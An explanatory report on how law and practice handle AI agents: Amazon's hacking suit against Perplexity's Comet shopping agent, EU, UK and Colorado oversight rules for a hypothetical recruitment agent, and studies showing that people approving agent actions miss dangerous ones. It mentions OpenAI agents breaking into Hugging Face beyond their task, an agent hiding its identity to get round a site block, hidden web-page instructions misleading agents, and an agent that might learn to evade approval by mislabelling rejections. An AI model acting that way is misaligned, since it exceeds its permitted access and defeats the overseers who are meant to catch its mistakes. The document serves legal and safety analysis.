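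### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 the start-up Perplexity released a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

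Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release, and again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. The dispute centred on the agent's failure to identify itself. Browsers send each site a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

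Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud on 4 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity's position was that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's summary in *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*.

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, at first sided with Amazon, though Chesney called the case close in a tentative ruling. On 9 March 2026 Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. Amazon had also spent well over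 $5,000, the minimum loss for a civil claim, on detecting and blocking the agent.

The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could be seen as "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

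On 4 August the court threw out the injunction and did not adopt the analogy of the key. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They found that the user had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. They relied on a technical description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by a digital rights group and its allies, which explained that only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon's servers directly, and Perplexity's servers never do. Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to access.

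The judges' second reason was that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity had entered illegally, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with a browser's assistant.

Amazon had relied on the Power Ventures ruling, which still stands. The judges replied that the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures entered Facebook's computers and had considered only whether the entry was authorised. Because a company that has not entered a site needs no permission, the judges did not decide whether a user's permission implies the site owner's.

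They also limited their decision to the facts of the case. On other facts, a company might control its agent in a way that means the company itself enters the site. For example, OpenAI's dots each have their own computer. If one visits a shop, the shop can argue that the visit did not come from the customer's machine.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case therefore went back to the district court with no injunction in force. Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint of 21 September, where it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

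The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms, but those terms bind the people who accept them, who are mainly customers. Amazon can close a shopper's account, but it then loses a customer. To win damages from the agent's developer, Amazon would have to show that the developer had also accepted the terms or had wrongly led customers to break them.

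### A statute written for human intruders

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers. In the act, "without authorization" describes someone with no right to enter at all, and "exceeds authorized access" describes someone who may use one part of a system but enters another. In both cases the access must be intentional. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

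Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive directly, so it would have had little trouble proving what Perplexity knew. Its claim failed because Perplexity itself had not entered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, which presents the opposite problem. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it cannot argue that a customer sent them, but nobody at the company had told them to attack Hugging Face.

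Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime, whereas an agent may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that the current CFAA was not the charge to consider for such incidents.

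Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that they should be treated as crimes. He said that if you replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison fairly describes how serious the conduct was, but it also shows a gap in the statute. A court can often attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but if an agent is legally a tool, it has no intent to attribute to anyone.

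Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, because after a second, third or fourth incident a developer knows what its agents can do. That is a strong argument for blaming the developer, but it is weaker as a reading of the CFAA, because knowing that an agent might break into something is closer to recklessness than to intending that it enter Hugging Face. One part of the Act punishes reckless damage, but only if the person's access was intentional.

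A California court may have to rule on a related question. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. The group seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing third parties' computers without permission. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. "Causes" fits a developer better than "accesses" does, but the group still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

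British and EU law leave much the same gap. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems were both written with a human attacker in mind. The Act applies only when a person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and the directive likewise covers intentional access.

The gap also affects households. Suppose the broadband agent logs in with the flatmate's saved password. This time the account holder has given no permission for the agent to inherit. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agent that runs on the shared laptop is the householder's tool, so the householder entered the account and the agent's developer did not. But the householder neither intended this nor knew about it, so quite possibly no one has committed an offence, even though the flatmate has suffered the kind of intrusion that hacking laws are supposed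 to prevent.

### Consumer law reaches further

In the autumn of 2026 some American lawyers and officials began looking to consumer protection law instead of hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, while hacking law may not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has taken the general position that companies answer for their agents. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

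The FTC can ask whether the company contained its agents properly before the break-in and whether it kept its promises about safety. Neither question depends on whether anyone meant to enter a computer. This suits agents better than a test of intent, because a developer's mistake is usually in the design or testing, weeks before the agent does anything.

The same definition covers harm to consumers, so a break-in that harms only another company's servers is a harder case. That company cannot sue under the federal statute and has to persuade the FTC to act. Consumer law also gives Amazon little help against Comet, since the consumers chose the agent and presumably like it.

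### What robots.txt can tell an agent

Site owners have an older way to turn software away, a short text file called robots.txt at a fixed address on the website. In it, they list crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk for purposes such as search engines or AI training, and ask each one to stay out of certain pages or the whole site. Digiday reported in August 2025 that Amazon had added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to its list, after earlier restrictions on Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner agent.

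A robots.txt file can ask automated visitors to stay out of a website, but it cannot block them. The internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. The rules also identify visitors by name. Meta's Muse browsed without identifying itself, so Amazon had no name to put in the file, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

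Even if an agent is built to obey robots.txt, it may be unclear whether the file applies to it. A crawler visits on its operator's initiative and may copy a million pages. The broadband agent opens the page that one customer wants, much as a browser does, and browsers ignore robots.txt. A site owner who wrote "no bots" in 2019 was probably thinking of bulk copying, not a customer trying to cancel a contract. But an agent that opens four hundred product pages to compare prices puts much the same load on the site as a crawler. The file cannot distinguish between the two purposes. At most, ignoring it would make it harder for an agent's developer to deny knowing that the owner objected.

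### How an agent can sign its requests

A user-agent string is also weak evidence, because any program can send any string. Signed identification is harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a method of signing web requests in 2024, and engineers have since adapted it for bots under the name Web Bot Auth. It works like this:

1. The company behind the agent creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its own website.
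2. Each time the agent requests a page, the company's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the name of the site and the time at which the signature expires. It adds a note of where to find the public key.
3. The site, or a security firm working for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches and is still valid.
4. The site decides whether to admit the agent, restrict it to certain pages or turn it away.

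A valid signature proves that the sender of a request has the company's private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts. A fraudster cannot pass off a program as the company's agent without stealing the key. The method is awkward for an agent like Comet's, which runs on the user's computer. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it, so the company would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy a separate key.

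The signature doesn't verify anything about the user. If the broadband agent signs its request and then enters the flatmate's password, both of the provider's checks pass because the agent is genuine and the login is correct. The signature also can't show whether the householder asked for this particular contract or whether hidden text on a web page has misled the agent. A visitor without a signature isn't necessarily human.

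Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write standards that help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would be under pressure to meet them. Knowing who is behind an agent is much harder than identifying the agent, because it requires a trustworthy link to a person or company, and the signature identifies only the developer.

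Honest agents that identify themselves with a signature are also easy to block. Developers will be slow to adopt signatures if the main result is that Amazon can find their agents faster.

### Who may shut agents out

Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has a motive to do this. It earned $47 billion from advertising in the first nine months of 2025, according to Practical Ecommerce, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings and prevents Amazon from seeing what shoppers look at. Amazon also offers its own assistant, Rufus, and a feature called Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands inside Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic'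 Shopping Tool*).

If every large platform admits only its own agent, shoppers will have to use agents that work for the platform. An independent agent could compare Amazon with its competitors, and the Ninth Circuit thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon has also targeted agents other than Perplexity's. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block the agents of Google and OpenAI as well.

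Amazon replies that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as other intermediaries such as food delivery apps already do. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. That reduces the risk of theft, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing with a customer's card. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that site owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong.

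The security argument is sound in general, since hidden instructions on web pages can make an agent act against its user's interests. But Amazon's evidence against Comet was weak. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and the judges noted that only one of those risks involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Security justifies setting conditions, such as signed requests, safe storage of passwords and the customer's approval before payment. If an agent meets all of them, security is a poor reason to refuse it, and the competition argument looks stronger. Amazon may still be able to refuse, because American law seldom forces a business to deal with a rival.

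A general right of entry for agents would apply to other sites as well as Amazon. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Small site owners also have reasons to exclude agents, even with no competing agent of their own to protect. If forty agents put a garden centre's last twelve olive trees in their baskets while comparing prices elsewhere, the owner needs to be able to block them.

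## What human-oversight law requires when the system acts

A job applicant cannot block an agent that runs an employer's recruitment inbox, and so depends on someone there to monitor it. Several laws try to ensure this kind of human oversight. The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to understand, check, correct and stop a high-risk system while it is in use. Data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and Colorado will soon let people ask for a human to review some decisions.

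Suppose the employer has 300 applications for a sales job and tells the recruitment agent to find ten people to interview. The agent ranks the applicants and emails a rejection to the other 290. The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to the agent until December 2027, but the data protection rules already do.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 mainly requires the provider, here the software company that sells the agent, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, here the employer, to put in place. The European Commission's text lists five things that the overseer, here a recruiter, must be able to do. Some are useful only if there is a pause between an output, such as the ranking, and its effect, such as a rejection.

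The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The agent doesn't have to pause for the recruiter to understand its limits, because the recruiter can learn in training that it is bad at recognising foreign driving licences. Monitoring does take a little time, because the recruiter has to notice that the agent is rejecting everyone with a foreign licence while some of those applicants are still being considered.

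The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This assumes that the overseer sees the output before the system acts on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning, but a recruiter whose employer wants 290 rejections approved before lunch may click through them anyway.

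Correct interpretation of the output, too, can prevent a mistake only if the agent pauses before acting. When the agent gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the recruiter needs to know whether the score predicts sales performance or counts matching keywords. A recruiter who finds out after the rejection email has gone can only explain the decision or apologise for it.

The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can decide not to use the agent before it starts, for instance by setting aside an application from a colleague's relative to read personally. The recruiter can disregard or override a ranking only if the agent pauses, but can reverse one without a pause, at least in theory.

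Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene or stop the system. This doesn't require a pause before every email, but the work has to last long enough for someone to interrupt it. An agent that sends 290 emails in forty seconds will have finished before the recruiter can stop it. The system must also halt "in a safe state". This state is easy to picture for a machine with a blade, but Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. The recruitment agent could have one if its provider defined it as no further emails, all unsent rejections back under review and the vacancy still open, though this wouldn't help the people who had already received a rejection.

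### The people an employer must appoint

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the employer, as a deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

For the recruitment agent, competence should include the ability to judge sales candidates, since someone who understands only the software cannot tell whether the ranking is any good. Authority should mean that the recruiter can stop the agent without first asking the manager who bought it. The article doesn't define support, but a recruiter with no time to look at the applications hardly has it. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart may show that the recruiter has authority, but not whether they have the necessary training or time.

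Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used on them. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer may have very few logs to keep unless the contract gives the employer access to them.

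### Approving, supervising or reviewing

An employer could organise the recruiter's work in three ways. The recruiter could approve each rejection before the agent sends it. Alternatively, the recruiter could supervise the agent as it sends the emails, with the power to stop it. Or the recruiter could review a sample of the week's rejections every Friday.

Article 14 does not specify whether a recruiter must approve an agent's decisions in advance or may supervise it as it works. The only confirmation it requires before anyone acts is the two-person check for remote biometric identification. Because the drafters wrote that requirement for one kind of system, it would be hard to read it into the article for all the others. Supervision is therefore permissible in principle. A Friday review of the agent's decisions is not enough on its own, because it gives nobody the ability to stop the agent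 while it works. It is still worth adding, because a recruiter who approves rejections one at a time may never notice that the agent has turned down every applicant over fifty.

The measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider could argue that an agent built to work independently should therefore not have to keep asking permission, while a regulator could argue that the more freely an agent acts, the stronger the controls on it should be. The regulator's argument is better for rejections, because oversight's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, including those to fundamental rights, and a wrong rejection can keep someone from getting a job.

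The agent could give the recruiter a chance to intervene without requiring 290 clicks. It could hold all its rejections until the next morning and show the recruiter the thirty applicants closest to the cut-off, with their CVs. This would delay the rejections by one night and restore the pause the recruiter needs to interpret the agent's decisions and override them, provided the recruiter opens the list.

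### Reversing a rejection or a deletion

Article 14 refers to reversing the *output*. If the output is the ranking, the recruiter can reverse it by moving an applicant from eleventh place to fifth in the database, but the applicant will still have received a rejection email.

The recruiter can send a second email withdrawing the rejection, but whether this undoes the harm depends on how much time has passed and what the employer has done since. After an hour, the applicant has only been briefly upset. After three weeks, the employer has interviewed ten other people and offered one of them the job, and the applicant may have accepted worse work elsewhere. A provider could argue that it has met the wording of Article 14 in both cases, since the recruiter was able to change the ranking. But a power to reverse the decision does not serve the article's aim of minimising risks to people's rights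 if it is used too late to help the applicant. A system designed to meet that aim would keep an interview place free until the recruiter had checked the rejections.

Deletion is a clearer case. Suppose the agent deletes the applications it has rejected. If the files go to a folder that the agent cannot empty, the recruiter can restore them. If there is no copy, the recruiter can't reconsider the application, and the logs may record only that the agent deleted it. The recruiter can reverse a deletion only if the provider has built in that ability beforehand. Data protection law requires employers to delete unsuccessful applications eventually, but nothing requires the agent to do so immediately.

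Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control over agents also depends on technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection. The criticism fairly describes what the Act's oversight article emphasises. It is less persuasive about what the article allows, because a provider can count a folder for deleted files, or a delay before sending, among its oversight measures.

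### When no person made the decision

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the recruiter's ability to intervene, while Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns whether anyone actually intervened.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A job rejection easily has such an effect. So if the agent sends 290 rejections while the recruiter watches a dashboard and never presses stop, the employer may have complied with the AI Act and still made 290 solely automated decisions. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents typically trigger.

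An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an exceptionally high volume of applications can make an automated first sift necessary. Three hundred applications for a sales job are probably not an exceptionally high volume.

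The employer could instead have the recruiter approve each rejection, but a token approval is not enough under the same guidelines. They call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice made token human approval riskier in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA disclosed its general method but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when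 the applicant had a poor score.

Part of the Court's reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from the one company that could give it. The bank could not have explained the calculation because it had never seen it.

By the same reasoning, if the recruiter approves 289 of the agent's 290 rejections in rank order without opening a CV, the ranking is arguably the decision. The comparison isn't perfect, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, each responsible for its own use of the data, while the employer runs the recruitment agent for its own purposes. If anything, that makes the employer's position worse, because it cannot say that somebody else produced the ranking.

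### An applicant whom no single step rejects

Another applicant writes a cover letter in Polish, which the agent translates clumsily. The agent does not recognise the applicant's diploma, so it leaves the qualifications field blank and sends an email on Friday evening asking for proof within 24 hours. When no reply comes, it marks the application "incomplete". It ranks only complete applications, so this applicant never gets a score or a rejection.

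Each of the agent's steps seems clerical, so the employer might deny that there was any decision. The SCHUFA ruling makes that hard to defend. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a number of acts that may affect a person in many ways, and it rejected SCHUFA's argument that its score was merely preparatory. The employer would be making the same argument if it called each of the agent's steps preparatory.

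The employer has a better argument about the word "solely", which is that a person helped cause the exclusion if the recruiter chose the 24-hour deadline. But the recruiter would have chosen it for everybody, and never heard of this applicant. A more sensible test is whether anyone with the power to prevent the exclusion considered doing so. Nobody did, so on that test the exclusion was solely automated.

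The ruling does not settle the matter, because it concerned a single number that a bank received and followed, whereas no number determined the outcome in this chain. The applicant would also struggle to bring a case, because they would know only that the employer never replied.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, no longer requires an employer to meet one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions. A British employer with a lawful basis for using the data may let the agent reject 290 people without anyone reading their applications. The employer must tell them about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

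Stricter limits still apply if the decision rests even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An agent that reads whole applications will often come across such data. If an applicant explains a two-year gap by mentioning cancer treatment and the agent marks the applicant down for it, the employer may have made a decision that the Act still restricts.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A Friday review comes after the agent has taken the decision, so it can serve as a remedy but not as involvement. A stop button that the recruiter never used is hardly involvement either. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an employer must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, so the involvement of a recruiter who simply follows a ranking is less likely to be meaningful. Ministers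 can make regulations specifying what does or does not count.

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that agents would lead to more automated decision-making as they took over more complex tasks. It also warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended work. The organisation that uses the agent remains responsible for complying with data protection law. An employer that tells an agent to "handle recruitment" without working out which decisions the agent will make can't plan a human's part in them.

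### Colorado's right to a second look

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or classifying people.

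The definition of a consequential decision includes an "action" about a person, so the law fits agents better than one that mentions only decisions. The definition excludes communicating a decision, so sending the rejection emails does not count by itself, but the ranking behind them does. It also excludes narrow procedural tasks that do not materially influence a decision. Marking the Polish applicant "incomplete" does influence the decision, because it removes the applicant from the ranking.

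Colorado relies on human review after a decision. An employer must give notice that it uses such technology, and within 30 days of an adverse decision must describe the technology's role and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then request "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it.

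The definition of that review is more exact than anything in Article 14. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. Primary evidence would include the CV itself, so a recruiter who checks only the agent's summary has not carried out the review.

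The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would go further by barring automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review and calling for a reviewer who did not make the original decision, whenever feasible. In one of its examples, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 people to interview. In another, an applicant is removed before the interview stage because of incomplete information, and the employer has to disclose this and say what was missing, which is the information the Polish applicant would need.

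The weak point is timing, because an employer could take 30 days to send its notice and, under the August draft, another 45 to complete the review. Even an applicant who replied the same day could wait 75 days, by which time someone else would probably have the job. The draft addresses this by requiring the employer to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", and by making reversibility a factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable. For a job, suspension would have to mean keeping a place open, which the draft does not state explicitly.

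It also allows some reviews to be limited. In an example about a shop's credit card, the reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, but need not look at the underlying evidence. That is reasonable for a fixed threshold, but it would be a poor model for a recruitment agent, which can work as its provider intended and still misjudge a person.

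The department revised the draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the standard for human review was still more prescriptive than the law. The Chamber also objected to the October draft's presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if it was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matched it. An employer can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate system. That is a good point about software that advises a recruiter, but it does not help an employer whose agent sent the rejections itself, since there was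 no independent judgement for the agent to agree with.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business can avoid that by having a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who meets these conditions takes the system outside California's rules, but the system is still covered in Colorado if its ranking affects who gets an interview. Both states' rules cover an agent that rejects applicants by itself, although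 California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use.

### Whether every agent can comply

Lawyers can read Article 14 as flexible enough for agents, because its measures vary with the system's autonomy and overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the particular risks of agents in principle but needs dedicated analysis in practice. Technical standards, still unfinished, may supply some of the detail. On this reading, the recruitment agent can comply if its provider designs oversight in from the start, so that the agent holds emails before sending them, keeps files recoverable and logs a reason for each exclusion.

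On a stricter reading, employers cannot lawfully use some agents for high-risk work at all. The recruiter must be able to "properly understand" the system and "duly monitor" it. Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that this is always technically feasible for agents that act directly on the world at superhuman speed. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach ill-suited to systems built to work largely without humans. Nannini and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, creates a risk that an agent will learn to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for filling vacancies quickly might learn to label rejections as "incomplete" because only rejections wait for approval.

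Data protection law supports the stricter reading. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An employer cannot give that explanation if nobody can work out why the agent excluded an applicant.

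The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different agents. Nannini and colleagues hold versions of both, given their conclusion about high-risk agents with untraceable drift. An agent that ranks applicants against fixed criteria and records its reasons can probably comply. An agent that has taken notes for six months on which candidates the managers like, and passes parts of the work to other agents, probably can't, even with a stop button. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives a provider some choice about how to make oversight work, but it doesn't remove the general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

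Providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, so an authority may not check this before the agent goes on sale. The employer may be the first to discover a problem. If the recruiter cannot explain why a run of qualified applicants has disappeared, the employer arguably has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to the applicants' rights. Article 26 would then require the employer to stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

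## Whether people can oversee an agent in practice

The law can require that a recruiter be able to stop a wrong rejection, but that only helps if the recruiter notices the mistake. Most of the evidence on how well people notice agents' mistakes comes from software developers, who were early users of agents. It suggests that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time miss many of the bad ones.

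### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions in more than 40%.

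Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

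An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and found that the model sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper bound. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

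### What a high approval rate can mean

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

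A 97% approval rate could reflect either careful or careless review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Someone who has watched the agent do the same job well for a month may also have good reason to look less closely. But a tired person clicking through dozens of prompts can produce the same rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may approve out of habit or because they need to keep working.

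Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no. This makes fatigue a more likely explanation for the 97%, but doesn't prove it, because someone may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach.

To tell reviewer fatigue from good agent behaviour, researchers need to know which requests were bad. For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

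The testers had no projects at risk, and someone protecting their own database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids the approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect on the files clear. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often review works.

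### Experiments on checking an AI's work

The problem is much older than AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and are less prepared to take over when it fails. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits aviation researchers with first describing automation bias. In one study it covers, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right answer, but only 46% when it suggested the wrong one.

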